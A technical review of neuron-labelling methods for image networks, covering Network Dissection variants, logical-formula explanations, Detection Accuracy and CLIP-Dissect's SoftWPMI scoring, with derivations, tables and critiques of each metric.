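Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, attribute the advantage of single channels to the activation function. With ReLU, a linear change to a layer's values before the activation function can be matched by a linear change after it only if the first change reorders the channels, multiplies each one by a positive number, or does both.

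A small example shows why a rotation does not qualify. Suppose two channels have the values (−1, −3). ReLU turns these into (0, 0). Rotating the values by 45 degrees first gives about (1.4, −2.8), which ReLU turns into (1.4, 0). No linear operation can convert (0, 0) into (1.4, 0), so the next layer cannot compensate for the rotation. Without an activation function, the next layer can compensate for any invertible linear change.

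If this explanation is correct, the advantage of single channels should disappear in layers without a ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. The share of interpretable units fell with rotation in a standard ResNet-50, as it had in AlexNet. It did not fall in a ResNet-50 they trained without the ReLU that normally follows each residual block. It rose in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function at that point.

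The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so their counts had less room to fall. This weakens the evidence from the modified ResNet-50 but does not explain the increase in ConvNeXt.

Raw CLIP neurons also lack an activation function, so they may not have the large advantage over random directions that single channels had in AlexNet. This is an inference, since all three networks were convolutional, but it fits Elhage and colleagues' argument about the residual stream.

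### Learned combinations of channels

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared single channels with a stronger competitor: a combination of channels trained to detect a given concept. They started from the concept and asked how well a layer's channels could detect it together. For each concept, they learned one weight *w*ₖ per channel and predicted a mask:

$$M(x;w)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[A_k(x)>T_k\big]\Big)$$

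The bracket equals 1 where channel *k* exceeds its Network Dissection threshold and 0 elsewhere. Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A pixel belongs to the mask if the result is above one half, which happens when the weights of the active channels sum to more than zero. Using a single channel is the same as setting all the other weights to zero.

Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights on one set of Broden images and measured IoU on another. They also chose the best single channel using the training images, which makes the comparison fairer. In a second task, they used each channel's average activation to decide whether a concept appears anywhere in an image. For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single channel.

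| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Deciding whether it is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

The exceptions seem to come mainly from training problems. Most of the pixel-marking exceptions had between 10 and 100 training images or covered less than 1% of an image on average. Of the 133 exceptions for conv5 in the second task, 103 had at most 20 positive examples.

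In the pixel-marking task, larger masks may account for part of the gain. A single channel highlights only 0.5% of all positions, which limits its IoU with large concepts. A combination can highlight a pixel wherever any channel with a positive weight is active, so its mask can be much larger. This could explain why scores for colours, which cover large areas, peaked at 128 channels, compared with 16 for objects and 8 for parts and materials. But mask size can't explain the whole advantage, because the second task uses no masks and combinations still did at least as well as single channels for 88% of concepts in conv5.

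The number of channels a concept needs also depends on the task. When the task was to decide whether a concept is present, accuracy levelled off at around 15 channels for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later used the full method and a 16-channel version as baselines, following Fong and Vedaldi's result for objects.

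Combinations raised scores five- to sixfold in networks trained without human labels, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels. Network Dissection had found few object detectors in self-supervised networks, and this result suggests that some of the missing concepts were present but spread over several channels.

One channel can also help to detect several concepts. For example, a conv5 channel in AlexNet responds to the torsos of farm animals and helps to detect sheep, horses and cows. In conv1, around 15% of channels were each the best single channel for at least 20 concepts in the pixel task. Many channels in other layers were not the best for any concept.

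Single channels are still informative. In conv5, channels with higher IoU for a concept also tended to have larger positive weights in the combination, and this correlation was statistically significant for 82% of concepts. But a good single channel is often one part of a distributed code. For concepts such as "dog" and "train", the best channel's mask did not overlap the concept at all in many images that contained it.

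In AlexNet, channels match concepts better than random directions do, as the rotation experiment showed, but usually worse than directions trained to match concepts. Fong and Vedaldi trained their directions on the concept labels, an advantage that a sparse autoencoder lacks. Their results show that better directions exist, but not that a method without labels would find them or that the network relies on them.

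### Logical formulas as labels

The second assumption is that one word can describe a channel. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the channels and the IoU score but replaces the single label with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Each concept has a mask of the pixels labelled with it. OR takes the pixels in either mask, AND takes the pixels in both, and NOT takes the pixels outside a mask.

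There are too many formulas to test them all. With 1,105 concepts and three ways of adding a term (OR, AND, AND NOT), there are about 12 billion formulas with three different concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search, which keeps only a few candidates at each step:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten with the highest IoU.
2. Extend each of the ten with every concept and every operator, and score the results.
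3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

They applied this to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The mean IoU was 0.059 with a maximum length of one concept, which is ordinary Network Dissection, and 0.099 with a maximum of ten, a 68% increase. Longer formulas brought little further gain.

A formula describes channel 106 better than a single label does. Network Dissection labels the channel "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The formula "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court" reaches 0.12, and a ten-term formula that adds baseball fields and tennis courts and excludes football fields reaches 0.17. The channel appears to respond to sports grounds in general, and no single label in the list covers them.

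Formulas also separate channels that share a single-word label. With single words, 42% of the labels in use belonged to only one channel. With formulas of three concepts this rose to 97%, and with ten every channel had its own formula. Mu and Andreas read this as evidence that channels are more specialised than Network Dissection suggests. A more cautious reading is that long formulas differ partly because so many are possible, and two similar channels can easily end up with different last terms.

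Beam search does not always find the best formula, because a good combination may start from a concept outside the top ten. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those built up one concept at a time. When the concepts' masks overlapped, 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best.

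### When a better formula describes a polysemantic unit

A higher IoU means that the formula fits the channel's mask better. It does not mean that the channel responds to one thing. La Rosa and Gilpin rewrite IoU in a form that makes the reason easy to see. Let *N* be the number of pixels in the channel's mask, *I* the number of those pixels that the formula covers, and *E* the number of pixels that the formula covers outside the mask. Then

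$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{I}{N+E}$$

Suppose that adding "OR windmill" covers *i* more pixels inside the mask and *e* more pixels outside it. The new score is (*I* + *i*)/(*N* + *E* + *e*), which is higher than the old one whenever

$$\frac{i}{e}>\mathrm{IoU}$$

At the mean starting score of 0.059, a new term raises IoU if it covers at least six pixels inside the mask for every hundred outside it. This is about twelve times the rate expected by chance, so the term must have some connection with the channel. But about 94% of the newly covered area can lie outside the mask, and the new term can be unrelated to the old ones.

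The formulas that Mu and Andreas print for individual channels show the consequence. The descriptions in the second column are theirs.

| Channel | Description | IoU, 1 concept | IoU, up to 3 | IoU, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Fields of plants | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| 26 | Aqueducts | 0.042 | 0.079 | 0.097 |
| 16 | Polysemantic: gyms, windmills, other | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| 21 | Polysemantic: bookcases, fire stations | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.116 |

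The aqueduct channel scores higher than channel 16 with one concept but lower with ten, because channel 16's longer formula lists ice rinks, basketball courts, windmills, hangars, fire escapes and subway corridors. That formula labels channel 16 more accurately, but the channel is no more selective than before. Ranking channels by the IoU of their formulas would still place it above a channel with a single clear subject.

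A long list of alternatives does not prove that a channel is polysemantic either. The formula for channel 7, "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field", lists examples of one general concept. The labels in another formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", seem unrelated, but Mu and Andreas found that the channel responds to vertical rails, for which there is no label. A person has to look at the images to tell such channels from polysemantic ones.

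Mu and Andreas did this for a random sample of 128 channels. They judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 40, or 31%, responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful combinations, they described 50 as groups of related words, 28 as visual patterns that the words did not name, and 10 as narrower versions of a labelled concept, such as water that is not blue.

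The formulas can still help predict how the network will fail. One channel that contributes strongly to the class "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos, a mixture that a single label would have hidden. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The same edit did not work on other networks, which suggests that the mixture is specific to this one.

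### Detection Accuracy

Since the search for a formula maximises IoU, a higher IoU is weak evidence that the formula is a better explanation. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, propose a second score to compare labels of different lengths. It counts images instead of pixels:

$$\mathrm{DetAcc}=\frac{\text{images in which the mask overlaps the labelled concept}}{\text{images that contain the labelled concept}}$$

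An overlap of any size counts. If 100 images contain a lamp and the channel highlights part of a lamp in 60 of them, its Detection Accuracy for "lamp" is 60%.

Makinwa and colleagues used both scores to compare Network Dissection's single-concept labels with formulas of up to three concepts. The table gives the share of units for which each kind of label scored higher.

| Network | IoU prefers the formula | Detection Accuracy prefers the formula | Detection Accuracy prefers the single label |
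|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 43.2% | 56.5% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 60.9% | 37.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.95% | 45.3% | 53.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 99.95% | 42.8% | 56.5% |

As formulas grew from one to ten concepts, the average IoU rose and the average Detection Accuracy generally fell. Much of that fall follows from how Detection Accuracy is defined. If two concepts never appear in the same image, the Detection Accuracy of "A OR B" is the average of their separate scores, weighted by the number of images containing each concept. Suppose a channel detects 60 of 100 bookcases and 15 of 50 fire stations. "Bookcase" alone scores 60%, but "bookcase OR fire station" scores 75/150, or 50%. Adding an alternative lowers the score when the channel detects the new concept less reliably than the old ones.

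Detection Accuracy removes IoU's reward for longer labels, but it does not solve the problem of polysemantic units. In the example, the label "bookcase" scores better, although it leaves out the fire stations that also activate the channel. The score does not count activations on images without the labelled concept. It also favours large concepts, because a scene label such as "bedroom" covers the whole image and one highlighted pixel anywhere in it counts as a detection.

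Makinwa and colleagues offer some evidence that Detection Accuracy is meaningful. For each channel in ResNet-18, they measured how accurately the network classified images in which the channel was active and its labelled concept was present. Across channels, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 with Detection Accuracy for single labels, but only 0.04 with IoU. For formulas of up to three concepts, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.12. These correlations do not show that channels which detect their concepts reliably cause the network to classify the images better.

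Detection Accuracy worked poorly for choosing labels. When Makinwa and colleagues selected the formula with the highest score from each beam, 438 of the 512 channels received a single word, and the correlations with the network's accuracy fell. The score was more useful for deciding when to stop the search, a rule under which 245 channels kept a single word. They examined these channels by hand and judged that the word summed up the longer formula for 179 of them.

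### Activations below the top 0.5%

IoU and Detection Accuracy, as described so far, use only a channel's highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extends the method to lower activations. It divides a channel's non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means, which groups similar values, and searches for the best three-concept formula for each range. Each range's mask contains only the pixels whose activations fall within that range. A faster search makes this practical by computing the exact IoU of about 130 formulas per channel, compared with about 40,000 for the original method.

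La Rosa and colleagues also report two scores that separate the kinds of error that IoU combines. Activation coverage is the share of the mask that lies on the labelled concept. Their version of Detection Accuracy is the share of the concept's area that lies in the mask. It is measured over pixels rather than images, so its values are not comparable with those of Makinwa and colleagues. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reports the same three scores. The averages below are for the last layer of ResNet-18.

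| Activations used | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection Accuracy (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5%, single label | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Top 0.5%, formula | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The labels for the lowest activation ranges have the highest IoU but are the least informative. They are often lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across many channels. La Rosa and colleagues found that untrained networks receive labels of this kind in every range. They call ranges with such labels unspecialised. In ResNet-18, 93% of the lowest ranges were unspecialised, compared with 37% of the second-lowest and almost none of the others.

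Large areas overlap a lot by chance, which can account for the high scores. If a range covers a third of all pixels and a formula covers half, a random overlap covers one sixth and the union covers two thirds. The IoU is then 0.25, close to the 0.27 in the table. An IoU of 0.27 would be excellent for a channel's top 0.5% of activations, but for a range this wide it could be due almost entirely to chance. IoU values are therefore comparable only between masks of similar size.

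The labels become informative above the lowest activation ranges. In many channels, lower activations match general surroundings such as buildings or sky, and higher ones match more specific objects. One channel responds to streets throughout, in increasingly specific settings. Other channels respond to unrelated concepts in different ranges. For example, the formulas for one channel include a windmill in one range, a closet in another and an amusement park in a third.

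La Rosa and colleagues examined 128 channels by hand and classified about 85% as polysemantic, counting a channel as monosemantic only if its labels from all activation ranges were related. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they looked only at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective and the numbers only indicative, but the difference suggests that a channel can look monosemantic in its top images and still respond to unrelated things at lower activations. These lower activations may also affect the network's decisions, since preliminary experiments by La Rosa and colleagues indicated that it uses several ranges to make them.

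Formulas require the same pixel-level masks as single labels. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating textual explanations of neurons, notes that this mostly limits the method to convolutional units. A coordinate of CLIP's CLS token has one value for the whole image and no activation map, so there is no region to compare with a mask.

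## Matching activations to text: CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect needs only one number per image, so it can score units that have no activation map, such as the coordinates of CLIP's CLS token. Oikarinen and Weng used it to label five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours and a search for logical formulas took well over fourteen.

### The algorithm

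CLIP-Dissect takes a network, a probing set and a concept set, and works in three steps:

1. CLIP turns every probing image and every word into a vector of length one. The inner products of these vectors form a matrix *P* with a row for each image and a column for each word. The entry *P*ₓ,ₜ is the cosine similarity between image *x* and word *t*.
2. The network under study processes the same images. For a convolutional channel, the method averages the activation map into one number per image. For a vision transformer, the code that Oikarinen and Weng published takes the unit's value in the CLS token. These numbers form the unit's activation vector *a*ₖ.
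3. A matching function compares *a*ₖ with every column of *P*. The word with the highest value becomes the unit's label, and that value is its score.

For hidden layers, Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 common words as the concept set. Their probing set combined the ImageNet validation images with the Broden images, without Broden's labels. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used the same two sets to study vision transformers in *From Colors to Classes*, and counted 113,305 images. With that many images, *P* has about 2.3 billion entries, but it only has to be computed once and can be reused for every unit of every network.

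### Four matching functions

The simplest function is the cosine similarity between the activation vector and a word's column:

$$\mathrm{sim}(t,a_k)=\frac{P_{:,t}\cdot a_k}{\lVert P_{:,t}\rVert\,\lVert a_k\rVert}$$

It performs poorly, and Oikarinen and Weng suspect that this is because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the unit. Another likely reason is that CLIP's similarities vary little. If each word's similarity to every image lies between 0.15 and 0.30, each word's column is mostly a constant, so the columns of different words point in almost the same direction.

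Later results fit this second explanation. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well different metrics score correct labels above incorrect ones, and cosine similarity ranked second, behind correlation. The concept vectors in that test were close to zero for most images. They also found cosine similarity to be very sensitive to a unit's average activation. Correlation subtracts the average first, so it does not have this problem.

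Rank reorder compares orderings. It rearranges the unit's activations into the order in which CLIP ranks the images for a word, and measures how far the rearranged vector *a*′ₖ is from the original:

$$\mathrm{sim}(t,a_k)=-\lVert a'_k-a_k\rVert_p$$

Suppose a unit's activations on three images are 9, 5 and 1, and CLIP ranks the second image highest for the word "dog", then the first, then the third. The rearranged vector is (5, 9, 1), which differs from the original by 4 in two places. If CLIP ranks the images for a word in the same order as the unit does, the distance is zero. Oikarinen and Weng set *p* = 3, which emphasises large differences, and used only the 5% of images that activate the unit most.

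WPMI, or weighted pointwise mutual information, looks only at a set *B*ₖ of the unit's most activating images. It first turns CLIP's similarities into probabilities with a softmax over the concept set, where β is a constant that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best words:

$$p(t\mid x)=\frac{e^{\beta P_{x,t}}}{\sum_s e^{\beta P_{x,s}}}$$

The probability that the word describes the whole set is the product of the probabilities for its images, and the function is

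$$\mathrm{WPMI}(t,a_k)=\sum_{x\in B_k}\log p(t\mid x)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

The prior *p*(*t*) is the probability that the word describes a random set of images. Subtracting its logarithm penalises words such as "photo" that suit almost any set. Oikarinen and Weng used 28 images, β = 2 and λ = 0.6.

The first term ranks words by their average CLIP similarity to the 28 images, because the logarithm of the softmax is β*P*ₓ,ₜ minus a quantity that is the same for every word. WPMI therefore in effect chooses the word with the highest CLIP similarity to the top images, with a correction for words that are similar to everything.

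### Deriving SoftWPMI

WPMI requires a fixed number of images, but one unit's concept may appear in ten images of the probing set and another's in a thousand. SoftWPMI replaces the fixed set with a probability *m*ₓ that image *x* belongs to *B*ₖ.

Let *X*ₓ be 1 if the image belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. The product over the set can then run over all images, because a number raised to the power of zero is 1:

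$$p(t\mid B_k)=\prod_x p(t\mid x)^{X_x}$$

Each factor equals *p*(*t*|*x*) with probability *m*ₓ and 1 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore 1 − *m*ₓ + *m*ₓ *p*(*t*|*x*). If the memberships are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \mathbb{E}[p(t\mid B_k)]=\sum_x \log\big(1-m_x+m_x\,p(t\mid x)\big)$$

Oikarinen and Weng estimate the prior by averaging the same expected value over the set *C* of all units in the layer:

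$$p(t)\approx\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}\mathbb{E}[p(t\mid B_j)]$$

$$\mathrm{SoftWPMI}(t,a_k)=\log\mathbb{E}[p(t\mid B_k)]-\lambda\log p(t)$$

In their experiments, membership falls linearly from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all other images. They set β to 10 and λ to 1.

With these settings, the memberships are barely soft. Every unit gets 100 images, each with a membership of at least 0.97, so the number of images is fixed, as in WPMI. Membership also depends only on an image's rank, so the method treats a unit whose activation drops sharply after ten images the same as one that responds almost equally to all 100. If a latent fires on fewer than 100 images, the remaining places go to images on which it is inactive.

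### What one image contributes

If a word fits an image perfectly, *p*(*t*|*x*) is 1 and the image contributes log 1 = 0. If the word doesn't fit at all, the probability is 0 and the image contributes log(1 − *m*ₓ). For the top-ranked image this is log 0.002, or about −6.2 nats (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). For the hundredth it is log 0.03, or about −3.5 nats. A misfit can therefore lower a word's score by only a limited amount, whereas in WPMI one image with a probability near zero can make the score very low.

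These extremes rarely occur in practice, because the softmax divides the probability among 20,000 words. Suppose CLIP gives an image a similarity of 0.28 with "dog" and about 0.18 with a typical word. With β = 10, "dog" is *e* ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the typical word, but its probability is still only about 0.00014. At the top rank, the image then lowers the score of "dog" by about 6.15 nats and that of a typical word by about 6.19. The score therefore depends on small differences between words that fit well and words that fit badly.

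When the probabilities are this small, a simpler formula is a good approximation. The logarithm for each image splits into log(1 − *m*ₓ), which is the same for every unit and cancels when λ is 1, and a part that is nearly proportional to *p*(*t*|*x*):

$$\mathrm{SoftWPMI}(t,a_k)\approx\sum_x w_x\,p(t\mid x)-\text{the layer's average of this sum},\qquad w_x=\frac{m_x}{1-m_x}$$

The score is thus roughly a weighted sum of CLIP's probabilities over the unit's top 100 images, minus the average of that sum over the units in the layer. The weights fall quickly with rank:

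| Rank of the image | Membership | Cost if the word doesn't fit at all | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 6.2 nats | 499 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 5.4 nats | about 220 |
| 50 | 0.984 | 4.1 nats | about 62 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 3.5 nats | 32 |

The top ten images carry about a third of the total weight, and the bottom fifty carry less than a quarter. If "dog" fits all 100 images as well as in the example, and the top images of most other units fit "dog" no better than they fit a typical word, the unit's score for "dog" is about 0.8.

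The size of the concept set also affects the scale of SoftWPMI scores. With 1,000 class names instead of 20,000 words, the average probability per word is twenty times as high, and the scores are much higher too. SoftWPMI values are comparable only within the same concept set.

### Final-layer units

The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class, so the correct label for each unit is the name of its class. Oikarinen and Weng used this to test the four functions on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the 1,000 class names as the concept set. For each probing set, the table gives the share of units that received exactly the right name. CIFAR-100 is a collection of very small photographs in 100 categories.

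| Matching function | CIFAR-100 | Broden | ImageNet validation | ImageNet validation and Broden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 89.9% |
| WPMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

SoftWPMI is best with every probing set, and Oikarinen and Weng made it the default. Its lead over WPMI is smallest on ImageNet images and disappears when the concept set is the 20,000 common words. That set lacks most class names, so Oikarinen and Weng used a sentence encoder, a model that turns text into vectors, to measure how similar each label was to the class name. The average similarity was 0.526 for SoftWPMI and 0.530 for WPMI.

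The 95% comes from favourable conditions that a hidden unit lacks. Training pushed each of these units to respond to one named class, the list contained every correct answer and no other words, and the ImageNet validation set has 50 images of each class. Oikarinen and Weng also chose the rank-based memberships because those performed best in their experiments.

With the 20,000 words and ImageNet images, CLIP-Dissect's similarity of 0.526 was still well above Network Dissection's 0.295 and the 0.279 of MILAN, a method by Hernandez and colleagues that trains a model to caption a unit's top images. Network Dissection scored lower partly because it had to choose from Broden's labels. When CLIP-Dissect used those labels too, with ImageNet images, its similarity fell to 0.420.

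A test on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 removes this difference. Oikarinen and Weng gave both methods the Broden images and labels, and counted only the 267 final-layer units whose class name is among those labels. CLIP-Dissect named 155 of them correctly (58.05%) and Network Dissection 117 (43.82%). This is a strong result for CLIP-Dissect, since only Network Dissection had access to the correct annotations. But a final-layer unit has one value per image, so the test doesn't use Network Dissection's main strength, which is comparing where a unit activates with where a concept appears.

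CLIP-Dissect can also name a concept that is absent from the probing set. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, but using its images, the method correctly named the breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This works because the score compares words, so "heron" only has to fit the dolphins a little better than it fits the top images of other units. Oikarinen and Weng present this as a strength, and it is one for units with a known answer. For a hidden unit, however, the method can choose a label for something that none of the unit's top images shows.

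### Ratings of hidden units

Hidden units have no correct label to check against, so Oikarinen and Weng used human ratings. Two evaluators rated 500 randomly chosen units, 50 from each of five layers in two networks. For each unit, they saw the ten images that activated it most and answered whether the label matched them, with "yes" counting as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. In a larger study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, three raters scored each unit's label from 1 to 5, for up to 200 units per layer.

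| Network and measure | conv1 | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, evaluators (0–1) | 0.805 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.410 | 0.695 |
| ResNet-50, evaluators (0–1) | 0.815 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.640 | 0.695 |
| ResNet-18, crowd (1–5) | 3.83 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| ResNet-50, crowd (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.50 |

The evaluators' average score was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng describe this as a good match for 65.5% of units, but many partial matches could produce the same average, because a "maybe" counts as half. They also give the range across layers as 55% to 80%, which leaves out the 0.410 for layer3 of ResNet-18. The two evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of units and opposite answers, one "yes" and one "no", for only 2.4%.

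The crowd's average was 3.57. Oikarinen and Weng also gave some units a random word from the concept set, and these labels averaged 2.61. Since the raters were generous even to meaningless labels, 3.57 is better judged by its lead of about one point over random than by its position on the 1-to-5 scale. Both studies found the best labels in the first and last layers, except that layer4 of ResNet-50 was level with layer1 in the crowd study.

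Two further tests avoid human raters. In the first, Oikarinen and Weng found the unit in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 that contributed most to the predicted class for each image, then guessed the class from that unit's label alone. The guess was right for 10.28% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.36% with Network Dissection's and 2.31% with MILAN's. Low accuracy is expected because the most important unit often detects something other than the class itself. All three methods labelled the same units, so the differences in accuracy come from the labels.

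The second test uses the weights connecting this layer to the output. If the labels are meaningful, a unit with a large weight towards the class "spider" should tend to have a label related to spiders. The correlation between a weight and the similarity of the unit's label to the class name was 0.12 across all two million weights, and 0.26 among the 50,000 largest. Both correlations are weak, but CLIP-Dissect does not use the weights, so they are independent evidence that the labels carry some information about what the units do.

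### The cut-off of 0.16

Oikarinen and Weng used the evaluators' answers to set a SoftWPMI cut-off for accepting a label. They chose 0.16, the lowest cut-off at which the units above it had an average rating of at least 0.75. Units at or below it averaged 0.526. Across all units, 69.7% in ResNet-18 and 77.8% in ResNet-50 score above the cut-off, so they conclude that 20% to 30% of units have no simple explanation.

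The separation is modest. Units that fail the cut-off still average 0.526, which is better than a "maybe", so many of them have labels that describe their top images at least partly. The published averages also don't fit the pass rates exactly. If units above the cut-off average 0.75 and the others 0.526, an overall average of 0.655 implies that only about 58% of the rated units passed. This is probably because the evaluators rated 50 units from every layer, while the pass rates count every unit and so depend mostly on the wide late layers.

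By the approximation above, 0.16 is also a low threshold in absolute terms. The weights add up to just under 10,000, so a unit reaches 0.16 when the weighted average of CLIP's probability for the word is about 0.000016 higher than is normal for the layer. If CLIP spread its probability evenly over 20,000 words, each would get 0.00005. A unit can therefore pass because CLIP assigns the word a somewhat higher probability for that unit's top images than for those of other units in the layer.

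### The influence of the layer's other units

The prior makes each unit's score depend on the rest of its layer. This helps in choosing a label, because it favours words that distinguish the unit from the layer's other units, but it makes scores harder to compare.

Suppose a unit responds to dogs, and the first part of its score for "dog", after the common constant cancels, is 1.3. For units that have nothing to do with dogs, the same part is 0.5. The unit's score for "dog" then depends on how many units in the layer resemble it:

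| Share of the layer's units that respond to dogs | Score of each dog unit for "dog" |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 |
| 25% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.32 |
| 75% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0 |

The unit's activations and top images are the same in every row. Its score is far above the cut-off of 0.16 in a layer with few dog units, but falls below it in a layer where three quarters of the units respond to dogs. In that layer, a more distinctive word, such as "terrier", may also replace "dog" as the label.

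The same formula also limits how high a score can be, because the average over the layer includes the unit itself. With λ = 1, no score can exceed the logarithm of the number of units, which is 4.2 for a layer with 64 units and 7.6 for one with 2,048. Scores with the 20,000-word list are normally far below this maximum, but it can matter with a short concept set and few units. With a single unit, every word gets a score of zero. The published code averages over whichever units it receives, so scoring only a sample of a layer also changes the scores.

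SoftWPMI scores therefore can't be compared directly between networks, or between layers with different populations of units. A layer of many near-duplicate units will score lower than a layer of varied units, even if every unit responds equally clearly to its concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, removes this dependence on other units by defining WPMI's prior as the word's average probability over all probing images.

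Dorszewski and colleagues applied CLIP-Dissect to four vision transformers, including CLIP's image encoder. They point out that the scale of the score depends on the concept set and the probing set, so they replace the threshold of 0.16 with each layer's mean score. These thresholds averaged 0.17 for three of the transformers and 0.21 for both the fourth, DINOv2, and a ResNet-50 included for comparison. The average number of units that passed per layer, out of 768, ranged from 309 to 331 across the transformers.

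Dorszewski and colleagues mainly find that early layers have many colour units, while late layers have many units for objects, animals and plants. Early layers also have fewer distinct labels. In the first layer of one model, "green" appears 19 times. They argue that less reliable labels cannot be the cause, since a similar number of units passes the score threshold in every layer. But the threshold is set at the mean, so layers with similar score distributions will have a similar share of units above it, whether the labels are good or bad. Their method can show which concepts are most common among a layer's best-matched units, but not whether one layer is easier to interpret than another.

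### Location and correlated concepts

CLIP-Dissect averages the activation map, so an activation of 49 at one position of a 7 × 7 map counts the same as an activation of 1 at every position. A unit that responds to birds and one that responds to the sky behind them can have nearly the same activation vector, and CLIP-Dissect would then give them the same label. Network Dissection would separate them because their masks cover different pixels. *WWW* (2024), which proposes its own method, lists CLIP-Dissect as able to explain what a unit detects but not where.

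Oikarinen and Weng call this the method's main limitation and show its effect on the early layers of a ResNet-152, where units respond to simple patterns. One unit was labeled "zebra" although it probably detects stripes. Another was labeled "underwater" although its concept is closer to "blue", a mistake that human annotators also made. In the worst case, a unit responded to white backgrounds and its label had nothing to do with them. CLIP describes the main content of a photograph, and captions seldom mention the background.

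Each of these labels names something that tends to occur with the unit's real concept. Some of the labels would describe the top images well, so a rater who sees only those images could accept them. To show that "zebra" is wrong, one has to test whether the unit responds to images of stripes without zebras. However, the method succeeds with many simple patterns. It found several colour units in the same network, and a unit for written text that MILAN missed.

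The vocabulary causes another kind of error, because the list of 20,000 common words is not limited to things that can appear in a picture and the softmax assigns every word some probability. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compared CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection by using them to label a ResNet-50 on 100 random resamples. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied labels and found concepts that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding", but it also tended towards abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". In the study by Dorszewski and colleagues, 204 of the 1,450 different words that served as labels were abstract words, names such as "firefox", or strings with no clear meaning such as "aaa".

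*CoSy* criticizes CLIP-Dissect because its descriptions come from CLIP, a model that is itself difficult to interpret. It is hard to say, for example, why CLIP associates a word like "bibliographic" with certain images. A strange label may mean that the unit responds to something strange or that CLIP has an odd association with the word, and the score is the same in both cases.

### Images below the top 100

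SoftWPMI gives no weight to images outside the top 100. Oikarinen and Weng checked whether labels also fit images with lower activations by sampling from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for some of their most interpretable units. The labels matched the top 0.1% well, but images from the top 1% and 5% started to show quite different things that were only slightly related to the label. Colour labels still fit better than object and scene labels.

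In the combined probing set, the top 0.1% is 113 images, almost exactly the number that SoftWPMI uses. The labels therefore fit the images that determined them but become unreliable slightly further down the ranking. This doesn't prove that the units respond to unrelated things, because, as Oikarinen and Weng note, the probing set has few images of each specific object. A perfect detector for one ImageNet class would rank its 50 validation images first, perhaps with a few more from Broden, but the rest of its top 1%, over a thousand images, would have to show something else. It matters whether those images activate the unit strongly or barely at all, and a ranking doesn't show this.

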